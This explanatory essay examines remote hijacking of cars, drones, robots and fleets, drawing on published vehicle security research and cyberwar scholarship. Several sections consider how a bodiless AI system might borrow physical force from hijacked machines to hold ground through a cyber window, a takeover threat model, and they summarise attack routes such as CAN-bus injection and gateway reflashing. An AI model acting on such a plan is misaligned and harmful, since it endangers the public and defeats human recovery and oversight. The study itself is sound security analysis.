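# Hijacking vehicles, drones and robots: how much physical force could an attacker, or an AI, borrow?

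## What does it mean to hijack a machine, and why might an attacker need one?

Many machines that move receive instructions from elsewhere. A pilot on the ground flies a drone by radio, a carmaker sends new software to customers' cars, and a warehouse computer tells wheeled robots which shelf to fetch. Hijacking such a machine means making it obey someone other than its rightful operator. A traditional hijacker climbs into the cab or cockpit, but a remote hijacker works from outside, sometimes from another continent, through the channels that bring the machine its instructions and information about its surroundings. Security researchers have demonstrated some remote takeovers in public. For others, the evidence is mostly the claim of a government or of the person who says they did it.

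A capable attacker, such as a state or an AI system, might want to hijack machines because a cyberattack alone can't hold ground, guard a building or turn away a repair crew. An intruder in the right computers can wipe an office network or black out a city district, but after a blackout an engineer can drive to the substation and restore the power by hand.

### Why the effects of a cyberattack fade

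The political scientist Erik Gartzke built an argument on this weakness in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). He argues that military force works either by punishing opponents until they give way or by seizing what they hold, and that punishment works only if the harm is large and lasting. Shutting down a grid or an airport may cause heavy losses, but Gartzke expects engineers to repair most such damage quickly and fairly cheaply, and a past loss gives the victim little reason to change course. He calls this temporary damage a "soft kill", which is useful only if the attacker uses the pause to do something permanent, usually with conventional force.

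Gartzke tests the idea on Pearl Harbor. Suppose the Japanese aircraft of December 1941 had carried "delay bombs", which disabled ships for hours, days or possibly weeks and then left them fit to sail. Japan would have started a total war with the United States and, without an invasion fleet ready to follow the aircraft, gained almost nothing. Gartzke therefore predicts, while admitting the view is unfashionable, that cyberwar should appeal most to strong states facing weak ones, because strong states already have the troops and ships to follow up.

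The cyber window is the limited time between a disruptive cyberattack and the defenders' recovery. It can close because the defenders repair the damage, or because the attacker loses access once the attack has revealed that a way in exists. According to *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, the victim must detect the attack, find the flaw behind it, take the weapon apart to learn its signatures, and write and install a patch. Until that work is finished, the attacker can use the same weapon again on other targets or even the same one. A skilled attacker might therefore reopen a window for a while, but would show the defenders more of the method each time.

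In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer examined five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017 that investigators attribute to hackers sponsored by Russia. He argues that hacking works by secretly exploiting a system that someone else designed and runs, which forces a trade-off between speed (how soon the operation produces an effect), intensity (how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches) and control (over the system, and over what happens through it). An attacker who improves one tends to lose on the others.

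The attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply show how much time and work a hijacking can take. The hackers sent their first deceptive emails to power company staff in May 2014. They took about five months to reach the industrial control systems and, by Maschmeyer's account, fourteen more to learn how to operate the equipment. In December 2015 they disconnected about thirty substations and cut off 230,000 people. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. For the next attempt, near Kyiv in December 2016, the same group spent 31 months in all and built malware that could in theory have permanently damaged machinery. The destructive part failed because the hackers got a detail of the network addressing wrong, and the outage lasted 75 minutes.

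Maschmeyer also mentions a blackout caused by physical sabotage. In November 2015, saboteurs destroyed the power lines linking Crimea to the Ukrainian mainland, and Crimean Tatars then prevented repairs, according to the headline of a New York Times report he cites. Hackers working remotely cannot stop repairs in this way.

Five operations in one conflict are a small sample, and one of them, NotPetya, fits the pattern poorly. This self-spreading program, which destroyed data in 2017, took six months to prepare and measurably reduced Ukraine's GDP. Maschmeyer interprets it as a case where the attackers gained scale but lost control, since the program also spread to victims outside the plan. The quick recoveries of 2015 and 2016 owed much to local luck, because the plants dated from Soviet times and their staff could still run them by hand. A newer system that can't be run by hand might stay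 down longer.

When force does follow, even a short window can be enough. On 3 January 2026 American troops seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas while much of the city was dark. President Trump credited the darkness to "a certain expertise that we have", and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that US Cyber Command had helped to prepare the operation, according to IT-Online's *Cyberattack probably took out Caracas power* (2026). La Tercera's *Cómo fue el ciberataque de Estados Unidos en Venezuela* cites unnamed officials who told the New York Times that most residents lost power for only minutes, while districts near the base where Maduro was staying lost it for up to 36 hours. The CIA's deputy director said in September that troops had Maduro within four minutes of landing (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission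 Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*). These accounts all come from the American side, and American strikes hit the city the same night, so it remains uncertain how much of the blackout the hackers caused. But the order of events is the one Gartzke describes, and the United States carried out the raid with its own helicopters.

### A reply, and what it leaves standing

Lucas Kello disputes that cyberattacks are so feeble. *Correspondence*, an exchange in the journal *International Security*, contrasts Gartzke's view with a passage in which Kello objects that computer attacks widen the range of harm possible between war and peace, and that a framework built around war misses this. His objection seems fair as a complaint about security policy, but Gartzke's test is still the right one for the narrower question of who ends up holding the building.

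Jason Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts that the trade-offs exist but thinks Maschmeyer draws too much from them. He argues that scholars tend to study one attacker against one target, while the most important operations involve one attacker and many targets. When Russian intelligence tampered with the software firm SolarWinds, for example, it gained access to 18,000 organisations and exploited over a hundred of them. Healey adds that a campaign of many small attacks may achieve what no single attack does. He also expects insecure connected devices to let attackers disrupt large industrial objects as well as information. He is more pessimistic than Maschmeyer about AI because he thinks only a handful of defenders can afford AI-driven protection.

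Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, accepts the scale but disputes its usefulness. The more systems an operation touches, the greater the risk of losing control of it, and he asks what goal, other than mayhem, an attacker would serve by shutting down the whole internet. He thinks new technology may shift the balance between speed, intensity and control, but doubts that it will abolish the trade-off. Both men had little evidence for their predictions about AI and connected devices. Healey's point about devices is the important one here, because one attacker might reach a whole fleet of connected vehicles through a single point of entry. But Healey's reply does not show that reaching the fleet would let the attacker direct it.

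An AI system without a body is the opposite of the attacker Gartzke has in mind, because it might be very good at breaking into computers but would have no soldiers, trucks or ships. If he is right, even a brilliant cyberattack would give it only a few hours or days before people restored their systems and came looking for it. To make the gain last, it would need human helpers, machines of its own, or borrowed force, meaning physical action obtained from machines that belong to others. Borrowed force seems the natural choice because the same hacking skill might also provide it, but it may last no longer than the disruption it was meant to outlast. Maschmeyer, in his answer to Healey, points out that soldiers keep control of their weapons after the enemy discovers them, whereas an intruder in someone else's system can lose everything on discovery because the owner can lock the intruder out.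 A hijacked truck has the same weakness as other intrusions. Whether an AI could use such machines at all depends on what anyone has so far managed to do with them.

### How a remotely operated machine works, and where an outsider gets in

A small drone hovering in gusty wind has to keep correcting its movement. Its sensors measure its tilt, rate of turn and position. A controller, a small onboard computer, compares those measurements with what the drone should be doing and works out a correction. Actuators, in this case the motors, carry it out. The cycle repeats, often hundreds of times a second. The operator sends commands into this loop over a control link, a radio, cellular or wired channel that usually also carries pictures and readings back.

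Machines differ in how much of the control loop runs on board. The driver of a remote-controlled toy car does nearly all the sensing and deciding, while a drone's pilot only tells it where to go and the drone balances itself. On-board control both helps and limits a hijacker. An outsider who gets a command accepted doesn't need to know how to keep the drone in the air, because its controller does that. But the controller also keeps applying the limits its makers built in, including any interlock, a device that blocks an action unless a safety condition holds.

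An outsider can enter this system in four places, and each gives a different kind of hold on the machine.

The most obvious way to interfere with a machine is through its control link. Jamming drowns the radio signal in noise, which cuts the operator off without putting anyone else in charge. The machine then follows its failsafe, a preset response to losing its link or position, such as hovering, landing or stopping. To command the machine, an attacker must send messages that it accepts as the operator's, which encryption and authentication are meant to prevent. An attacker has to be nearby to reach a short-range radio link, but may be able to reach a cellular connection from another country.

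An outsider can also leave the link alone and deceive the machine's sensors, usually by spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A common target is satellite navigation (GNSS), such as GPS. The controller still works correctly but acts on false information. Because spoofing moves the machine indirectly, the attacker has to predict how the controller will react. Other sensors on board may also contradict the false signal.

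An attacker can gain deeper control through the onboard software. Code running on the machine's own computers can read the sensors and issue orders. In a car, for example, it may be able to send messages over the CAN bus, the shared wiring that connects the car's small computers. This again requires the months of study that Maschmeyer describes, because internal systems may differ a good deal between models, and what an attacker learns about one won't necessarily apply to the next.

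The last entrance is the fleet server, the maker's or operator's computer that updates, monitors or commands many machines. It is the one that matches Healey's one-to-multitude attack. An intruder there may not need to defeat each machine's protections, because the machines already accept orders from the server. But the intruder can do only what the server can do, which may be limited to unlocking doors and reporting positions. If the server can install new software, the intruder can do much more. The owner, however, has a single system to inspect and shut down.

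### Watch, stop, trigger, steer

A scale of four grades of control describes what an attacker could make the machine do after getting in, because you can't tell this just from where they got in.

| Grade | What the outsider can do | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | See the machine's data, such as its position or camera picture | A stranger looks into a nursery through the baby monitor |
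| Stop | Disable the machine | A prankster hits the emergency button on an escalator |
| Trigger | Cause single actions | A burglar with a copied remote opens a garage door |
| Steer | Direct the machine continuously to a chosen end | A child whose handset shares a radio channel with the neighbour's drives the neighbour's toy car across the lawn |

Watching belongs on the scale because it often comes before hijacking and newspapers report both in the same words. It is not hijacking in the strict sense, since the watcher has not yet made the machine obey. A headline that says "hacked" can mean any of the four levels, whether someone looked through a robot's camera or drove the robot into a wall. In Ukraine, "Hackers inside power companies" would have been a true headline in the autumn of 2014, when the group could do little but look around and learn, and also in December 2015, when the same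 group was opening circuits.

Attackers don't all go through the grades in order. Someone with a jammer can stop a drone without seeing any of its data, and the burglar at the garage door doesn't see any data either. But to steer a machine, an attacker needs to know what is happening as the machine and its surroundings change, either through its sensors or by standing close enough to see it. The attacker can manage with less information only when the machine can find its own way and needs just a destination.

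The grades differ sharply in how much physical force they give an attacker. Watching a machine gives none. Stopping one creates an obstacle, which may matter a good deal if the machine is a truck in a tunnel. Triggering one gives a single push, at a moment the attacker chooses but often in a place they did not choose. Only steering gives force that an attacker can aim, and aim again when the defenders respond, which is what they would need to hold a building through a cyber window. The scale leaves out how many machines the attacker has and for how long. Stopping ten thousand cars for an afternoon would be a far bigger event than steering one car for ten minutes, even though the attacker could not send any of the stopped cars anywhere.

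## Can someone drive a hacked car from a distance?

In a modern car, most of the pedals, switches and buttons send messages to small computers, which then work the engine, the locks or the lights. These computers share a network called the CAN bus. Any computer on it can send messages to all the others, so an outsider who gets onto it can imitate almost any part of the car. Since 2010, security researchers have been testing which parts respond to imitated messages and from how far away an outsider can send them. They have shut off an engine, disabled brakes and turned a steering wheel without touching the car. On the car they documented in most detail, a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, those three things worked only at about 5 to 10 miles per hour (8 to 16 km/h), and the researchers describe no attempt to send the Jeep anywhere in particular.

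### From a cable to a phone call

The public research began with *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), for which Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego plugged into the internal network of an ordinary car. They could change the speedometer reading, shut off the engine, and apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did with the pedal. On the scale of control, this counts as "stop" and "trigger". Critics answered that anyone who can plug equipment into a car can also cut its brake lines. That objection is fair for an attacker who targets one driver and can get to the car, but it doesn't address an attacker in another city.

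A year later, researchers at the same two universities tackled the objection in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues took a moderately priced sedan, one of between 100,000 and 200,000 built that year, and found several ways into it that didn't require them to plug in anything themselves. They altered a music file so that it played normally on a PC but sent their own messages over the CAN bus when the car played it from a CD. They took over the device that garages use to update cars' software, and wrote a program that could spread from one such device to the next and infect every car a mechanic connected. They also got in over Bluetooth, either through an infected phone that the owner had already paired with the car or by guessing the pairing code. Guessing took about ten hours on average, and the car had to be running. But if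 a thousand cars left the same car park in a day, the researchers expected to get the code of at least one within a minute.

The car's built-in phone let the researchers attack from the greatest distance. The sedan could call for help after a crash, and it exchanged data with the maker's call centre over an ordinary voice line by turning the data into sound, as dial-up modems did. The software that received the sound mishandled messages longer than its programmers had expected, so an overlong message could carry the attackers' own program into the car. The car checked the caller's identity first, but that check contained a mistake, and the researchers estimated that they could get past it after about 128 calls without the driver noticing any of them. In one test they took over the phone unit by calling the car from an office phone and playing it a recording from an iPod.

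Once inside, their program connected to an internet chat server and waited for commands. Two cars more than 1,000 miles apart joined the same channel and responded to a single command, which for safety only sounded a chime. The researchers also made a car report its position and record conversations in the cabin. So by 2011 an outsider could monitor a car from any distance, and could probably also stop it or trigger its brakes, because every route in led to the same internal network that the team had explored by cable the year before.

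Checkoway and colleagues say that each route gave them "complete control over the vehicle's systems", but this meant only the systems that contained a computer, and steering was one of the last parts of most cars without one. The closest the team came to moving a car was a staged theft, in which their program unlocked the doors, started the engine, released the lock that holds the gear lever in park and bypassed the immobiliser. An accomplice then climbed in and drove, but only forwards and backwards, because the researchers did not want to break the steering lock. They also mention a scenario in which somebody infects large numbers of cars and releases all their brakes at high speed, but they call it highly speculative because nobody had any experience of such an attack.

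### How steering came within reach

Carmakers then began to sell cars that could park themselves and nudge a drifting driver back into lane, which requires power steering that a computer can control. In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek a grant to build tools for studying cars. With equipment plugged into a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius, they showed that messages on the CAN bus could control the steering too. In their 2015 paper, *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, they recall that the industry again pointed out that the attack had needed physical access. Toyota said it concentrated on preventing wireless attacks from outside the vehicle and believed its systems were "robust and secure".

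To find out, Valasek and Miller needed a car they could attack wirelessly. *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) compared the designs of many models by how many remote entry points each had, how hard it would be to get from there to the computers that control the brakes and steering, and what those computers would do if they received a forged message. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee and two other vehicles looked like the most promising targets, and only the Jeep fitted their budget.

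### The Jeep, from the phone network to the wheels

The computer behind the Jeep's dashboard touchscreen ran the radio and navigation. It also had its own cellular connection, through the American carrier Sprint, and was linked to both of the car's CAN buses, which created a path from an outside network to the brakes.

The programs in this entertainment unit passed requests to each other through an internal message service, which required no password and would run any command it received. That may be tolerable if only the unit's own programs can reach the service, but outsiders could reach it too. Valasek and Miller first connected through the car's Wi-Fi hotspot, which had a range of about 32 metres and which they assumed most owners didn't pay for. They later found that the service also accepted connections over the cellular network. They expected Sprint to stop one customer's device from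 contacting another's, so they bought second-hand miniature cell towers to run a small network of their own. But any device on Sprint's network could contact any other, anywhere in the country, and Valasek, in Pittsburgh, connected to the Jeep in St. Louis.

At this point they could control the radio and ventilation fan and track the car's position, but they could not control the brakes. The unit's main processor could reach the CAN bus only through a second chip, which accepted only a fixed list of requests. So they replaced the second chip's software with a modified version, which the chip accepted because nothing checked who had written it. The replacement took about 25 seconds and restarted the unit, which might have alerted the driver. A mistake during the replacement would have wrecked the unit.

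They could now send whatever they liked to the car's other computers. *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a public warning issued in 2016 by the FBI and the road safety regulator NHTSA, groups the results by how fast the car was moving. The grades come from the scale of control.

| What the researchers could do | Speed at which it worked | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Read the car's position | Any | Watch |
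| Work the door locks, turn signals, radio and ventilation, and falsify the rev counter | Any | Trigger |
| Shut down the engine | 5 to 10 mph | Stop |
| Disable the brakes | 5 to 10 mph | Trigger |
| Turn the steering wheel | 5 to 10 mph | Partial steer |

The dependence on speed comes from the difference between normal messages, which circulate whenever a car is running, and diagnostic messages, which usually appear only when a mechanic is testing something. Diagnostic messages can do more. One of them, for instance, lets a garage bleed the brakes, which disables them in the meantime. Most of the car's computers ignore diagnostic messages once the car is moving faster than about 5 to 10 mph. This rule was probably the Jeep's best protection against Valasek and Miller, although they point out that an attacker who learned to forge the speed reading might get around it.

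Automatic parking and collision braking use normal messages, which this limit does not affect. But the genuine parking computer and collision system kept sending their own messages, which contradicted the forged ones. The Prius's brake computer had followed whichever message arrived more often, so the researchers only had to send theirs faster. The Jeep's brake computer switched collision braking off when the messages conflicted. The parking system also switched off, though the wheel might move a little first. To turn the wheel properly, the researchers had to silence the genuine parking computer, and the only way they had found to do that was with a diagnostic message, so the speed limit still applied.

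This gives an attacker only partial control of the car. Valasek and Miller report turning the wheel and disabling the brakes, but nothing that makes the car speed up. From the data they describe reading, an attacker could learn roughly where the car is, but not where the kerb is or who is crossing the road. An attacker following in another car could see those things, but would then be nearby. *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (Miller, 2019) includes a photograph from a test in which the researchers turned the steering wheel remotely and then needed a tow truck to get the Jeep out of a ditch.

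Miller goes further in his article than the pair did in their 2015 paper, writing that after some more research they could control "steering and braking at speed". He doesn't explain how they got past the speed rule, though he lists a paper on injecting CAN messages that they published in 2016. Sprint had closed the long-distance route by then, so anything they did after July 2015 needed someone close to the car or inside it. The claim is plausible, since they had already suggested where to look in the 2015 paper, and if it is right, skilled people could overcome the speed rule with more time. But it is weak evidence for remote driving, because it is a single sentence about a car that the two men had been taking apart for years.

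### How the route closed

Valasek and Miller told Fiat Chrysler about the open message service in October 2014. In March 2015 they told the company that they could rewrite the second chip, and in May that they could get in over the cellular network. Chrysler released a patch on 16 July, and *Wired* published its article about the Jeep on 21 July. On 24 July, Sprint blocked the traffic that the attack relied on and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. According to the FBI, NHTSA considered the flaw an unreasonable risk to safety partly because the researchers were about to publish most of their work.

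The patch had to be installed on each car separately. Owners could use a USB stick that Chrysler posted to them, download the update, or visit a dealer. Sprint's block protected every car at once, and owners didn't have to do anything. The recall was still necessary because an attacker near an unpatched Jeep could still get in, though only over Wi-Fi or with a miniature cell tower.

Relying on a carrier is a serious problem for an attacker who wants to borrow cars during a cyber window. Sprint could cut the connection to hundreds of thousands of vehicles at once, and it took three days to do so after the story became public. An attack that brought down the phone network would also cut off the attacker's own route to the cars.

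Before July 2015, however, the flaw had stayed open for at least nine months after the researchers first reported it, and an attacker who kept quiet might have had longer. Miller says he and Valasek attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and reprogrammed its computers tens of times, and the car never reported a problem to Chrysler or took any significant defensive action. An attacker could have done all the preparation without anyone at Chrysler finding out.

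### Many cars, but a year's work on each kind

Before the recall, Valasek and Miller tried to estimate how many vehicles they could have reached, using a method biologists use to count fish. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch some more. They then multiply the sizes of the two catches and divide by the number of marked fish in the second, so fewer marked fish mean a larger estimate. In one session of scanning Sprint's network, Valasek and Miller found 2,695 vehicles and came across 21 of them more than once, which gave an estimate of between 292,000 and 471,000. The recall covered about three times the upper figure. The scan could find only cars that were switched on, which may explain part of the gap, and the researchers admit that their set-up didn't quite fit the method's assumptions.

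They also thought that someone could write a worm, a program that spreads from car to car without the drivers' help. They didn't write one, and asked their readers not to either. Getting into a particular car was harder than getting into many, because the attacker would have had to search the network for it. The connections were slow, so they thought this might take a few hundred devices searching at the same time. This is a problem for an attacker who wants physical force, because a car is only useful if it is in the right place.

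The vehicles that answered the scan covered sixteen combinations of model and year, from the Dodge Viper sports car to heavy Ram trucks. They shared a family of entertainment units, so the same way in probably worked on all of them, although the researchers did not break into strangers' cars to check. The researchers had not worked out which messages make the other fifteen move. They had earlier spent a year doing this for the Ford and the Toyota, and they say they weren't in a hurry to repeat it for the Jeep, so they picked out a few functions as examples.

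Even the examples took the Jeep researchers some effort. They bought the garage equipment that mechanics use on Chrysler vehicles, for over $6,700 plus $1,800 a year for a subscription, and studied its software. The Jeep's messages include a checksum, a value calculated from the rest of the message, and the formula was more complicated than in the cars they had studied earlier. To find the formula, they had to order a spare parking computer, open it to identify the processor, and read through the computer's code. The 2011 team had also bought duplicate units because they expected to ruin some of them.

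Checkoway and colleagues did not test whether an attack on one car works on others, but they saw significant evidence that some attacks carry over between models from the same maker, because makers prefer to build many models on a few common platforms. The Prius trick that failed on the Jeep is evidence that attacks don't carry over, at least between makers. So far, the same ways in have worked across models that share parts, while control of the wheels and brakes has needed separate study.

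Few people have publicly repeated the exercise. Miller and Valasek released more than 300 pages of papers and all their tools, hoping that others would work out how to control other vehicles. Miller wrote in 2019 that the only group to produce similar work was Keen Security Lab in China, which broke into a Tesla Model S in 2016. The Jeep and the Tesla both had a gateway between the entertainment unit and the CAN bus. The attackers reprogrammed both gateways, which didn't verify the code they received. Tesla afterwards made its gateway accept only code with a valid digital signature. Miller thinks that if the Jeep's gateway had done the same, he and Valasek would have given up there and shown only that they could take over the entertainment unit.

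The small number of published attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because an intelligence service that could steer a car remotely would have no reason to publish its method. It does suggest that developing an attack was slow and expensive for people outside the car industry. An attacker would have to finish that work before the window for a cyberattack opened.

### Attacks on parts that the carmaker did not fit

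The FBI's 2016 warning also covered gadgets that owners or dealers add to a car, such as the trackers that some insurers ask drivers to plug into the diagnostic port. Such a device can give the car a wireless connection that the carmaker never planned for.

Ten years later, researchers at the University of California San Diego found a flaw in the KARR Security System, an anti-theft device sold to car dealerships (DeGeurin, 2026, *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*). The device is in at least two million vehicles, including Hondas, Toyotas, Fords and Jeeps. Using an app they wrote, the researchers could lock and unlock the doors, sound the horn, flash the headlights and prevent the car from starting.

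Among the grades of control, this is trigger, plus a limited form of stop. The device could only keep an engine that was already off from starting, so an attacker could strand a parked car but not halt a moving one. The attacker also had to be within Bluetooth range of each vehicle. Someone walking through a car park could immobilise many cars, which might delay a repair crew or a police force, but could not make any of them move.

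This flaw took longer to fix than the Jeep's. Acrisure Protection Group, the company behind the device, reportedly heard about it in January 2025 and released a patch about eighteen months later, on 20 July 2026. Many drivers never paid for the device and may not know they have it, so some will probably never install the update. KARR Security told DeGeurin that it had not seen anyone use the flaw to break into or steal a car.

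Other weak points are outside the vehicle. *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) reports Swedish research that found more than a third of the software vulnerabilities in connected cars came from external apps, websites and cloud services. That is a share of the flaws, not of the cars an outsider could steer. A flaw in an app may expose only a customer's name and address, or it may unlock the doors. Even in the Jeep, where the attackers controlled the entertainment unit, reaching the steering took a second break-in and a good deal of study. But an attacker who gets into a cloud service does not have to search a phone network for cars one at a time, because the service already has a list of them.

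## Can a whole fleet be stopped or commanded at once?

Makers and operators of connected vehicles keep lists of those vehicles for ordinary reasons, such as installing updates, tracing stolen cars and sending taxis to customers. They do this through a fleet server, where one login, one software update or one dispatch instruction can reach every vehicle on the list.

An intruder's control over a fleet depends on which commands the designers built in. If they included a command for the horn but none for the steering, the intruder could sound the horns of ten thousand vehicles but couldn't steer any of them. A software update might add a steering command, but someone would first have to study that vehicle model and write the software, as Valasek and Miller did for the Jeep.

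### A dealer's immobilisers and a carmaker's server

In February 2010, customers of Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, began calling to say that their cars wouldn't start or that their horns wouldn't stop. The dealership had fitted the cars with a small unit under the dashboard that let staff block the starter if a buyer fell behind on payments, or sound the horn if a repossession agent thought the owner was hiding the car. Staff gave the command on a website and a pager network relayed it to the car, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010).

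*Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) describes a remote attack that affected more than 100 cars. Police charged a 20-year-old whom the dealership had recently let go, and said he had logged in with a former colleague's password. The intruder needed a password and a web browser, but no knowledge of how cars work. The dealership at first suspected mechanical faults, although someone had already been altering its records, listing the dead rapper Tupac Shakur as the buyer of a 2009 vehicle. The trouble ended when the dealership reset its passwords, and the access logs led police to a suspect.

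The KARR anti-theft device allowed the same mix of trigger and limited stop, but the Austin intruder could strand cars all over the city from one computer without going near them.

Seven years later Jason Hughes, a Tesla owner who resold parts from wrecked Teslas, got into a server with far more reach. According to Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack*, he combined several small flaws in Tesla's network to reach "Mothership", the server through which the company exchanged data and commands with its customers' cars. Another flaw let him pose as any car in the fleet if he knew its identification number, and he had access to Tesla's database of those numbers. He could then read the car's data and send it commands.

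Hughes reported this to Tesla in March 2017. On the phone with the company's head of software security, he asked for the identification number of the nearest Tesla, which was in California, and moved that car from his home in North Carolina. He used Summon, a feature that lets owners move an empty car forward or backward by a few dozen feet. Tesla fixed the main flaw within hours and the rest within days, and paid him $50,000. The story comes from Hughes and one journalist, who had some evidence of his own because Hughes had correctly located the journalist's car from its number.

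Hughes moved only one car. If he had sent the same command to every Tesla that supported Summon, many parked cars might have lurched a short way into the road. That would have been dangerous, but he could not have sent them to a destination of his choosing.

In February 2026 Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told a Senate committee that nobody had ever taken control of the company's cars and that outsiders cannot reach the driving controls. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress 'no one has ever' taken control* disputes the first claim and seems right, citing Hughes and Keen Security Lab, whose researchers operated a Model S's brakes from 12 miles away in 2016. Moravy may still be right that a protected layer now shields the driving controls, but Hughes didn't need to break through one, because the car already accepted Summon requests from the server and a request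 that looked genuine was enough.

### Locked tractors and misdirected taxis

A rightful owner can use the same kind of power against a thief. In 2022 Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, according to CNN. They sent some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya, but couldn't switch on the harvesters there because someone had locked them remotely. The machines' GPS units showed which village they were in.

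The evidence for the lock comes from a single contact in Melitopol, whom CNN kept anonymous for their safety. The Drive's *John Deere Tractors Stolen by Russia in Ukraine Remotely Disabled* (2022) points out that none of the reports identified who had sent the command. If the account is true, an owner may be able to shut down a machine after a hijacker has carried it off, as long as the owner's server still works. A cyberattack that disabled the server could remove that defence. The lock may also only delay someone who has the machine, since the same contact said the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it.

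The attackers who came closest to steering a fleet did it through human drivers. On the morning of 1 September 2022, drivers for Yandex Taxi, a Russian ride-hailing service, received a burst of false orders to the same part of western Moscow. The company confirmed the attack and said "several dozen drivers" had received the orders, Newsweek reported. Yandex had a motive to understate the number, but nobody produced evidence for the claim, made in a widely shared tweet, that the hackers had summoned every available taxi in the city. Traffic on part of Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road into the centre, stood still for about 40 minutes, according to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit*. Yandex stopped the orders and said it had closed the security gap.

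The attackers chose where the taxis went by making drivers believe a customer was waiting. They did not control the vehicles. Deceived drivers will go to an ordinary address, but they won't ram a gate, and they leave once they see that nobody is there. A driverless taxi might not detect the deception.

### The Norwegian bus test

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested in 2025 what a bus maker could do to its buses remotely. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes tests of two electric buses at an isolated site inside a mountain. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong. The other, a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL, could not receive software over the air, so VDL could not access it that way.

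Yutong, by contrast, had direct digital access to each bus for updates and diagnostics. It could also reach the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable, but did not find that Yutong could drive it. Ruter said the buses cannot be operated remotely and that their cameras have no internet connection, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). In the same report, Movia, a Danish public transport company, cited advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway as showing that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus.

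Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. It said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not the vehicle's controls. Yutong and Ruter agree about steering but differ on the power supply, where Ruter's finding is more specific and comes from a test. Yutong's promise to get approval also binds only its own staff, and would stop an intruder only if the bus itself refused unapproved updates. Ruter adds that experts had found flaws, since repaired, in a Chinese software update platform that Yutong uses, so Yutong may not have been the only possible threat.

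None of this shows that Yutong meant to sabotage buses. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) notes that anyone building a secret off-switch would probably have hidden it better. Movia's advisers stressed that the problem affects every vehicle with this kind of electronics, wherever it was made.

Ruter could act quickly because the bus had a single connection between its critical systems and the outside world. Ruter began installing a way to delay incoming signals, so that its staff can look at updates before they reach the bus. It is also developing firewalls and tightening its purchasing requirements. Ruter compares the current buses to a 2016 car. It warns that the risk will grow as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy, and as their systems become more integrated and harder to separate.

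Governments moved more slowly. Ruter informed the national and local authorities and met Norway's transport ministry, which Ruter says wants to solve the problem jointly. In February 2026 a commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, still called for "appropriate policy responses" to vehicles that receive software over the air. Restrictions on importing foreign vehicle software, which a later section covers, address the same worry more broadly. Chinese regulators acted on driverless fleets in 2026, but after a breakdown that nobody has publicly blamed on hackers.

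### What a stopped fleet does to a city

Robotaxis show what an attacker might achieve with the stop command alone, because two fleets have come to a halt without any known attack.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and waits in place for the answer. At about 5 p.m. these requests began arriving faster than staff could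 answer them. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but some cars stopped more than once. Waymo says that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, at least 63 times by SFCTA's count.

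Even so, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026. At the hearing, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so the public record shows only that the disruption lasted roughly an evening.

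The stalled cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that someone might have to free particular cars before the others can move, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car separately. A later section describes a traffic model of how many disabled cars it takes to jam a whole city.

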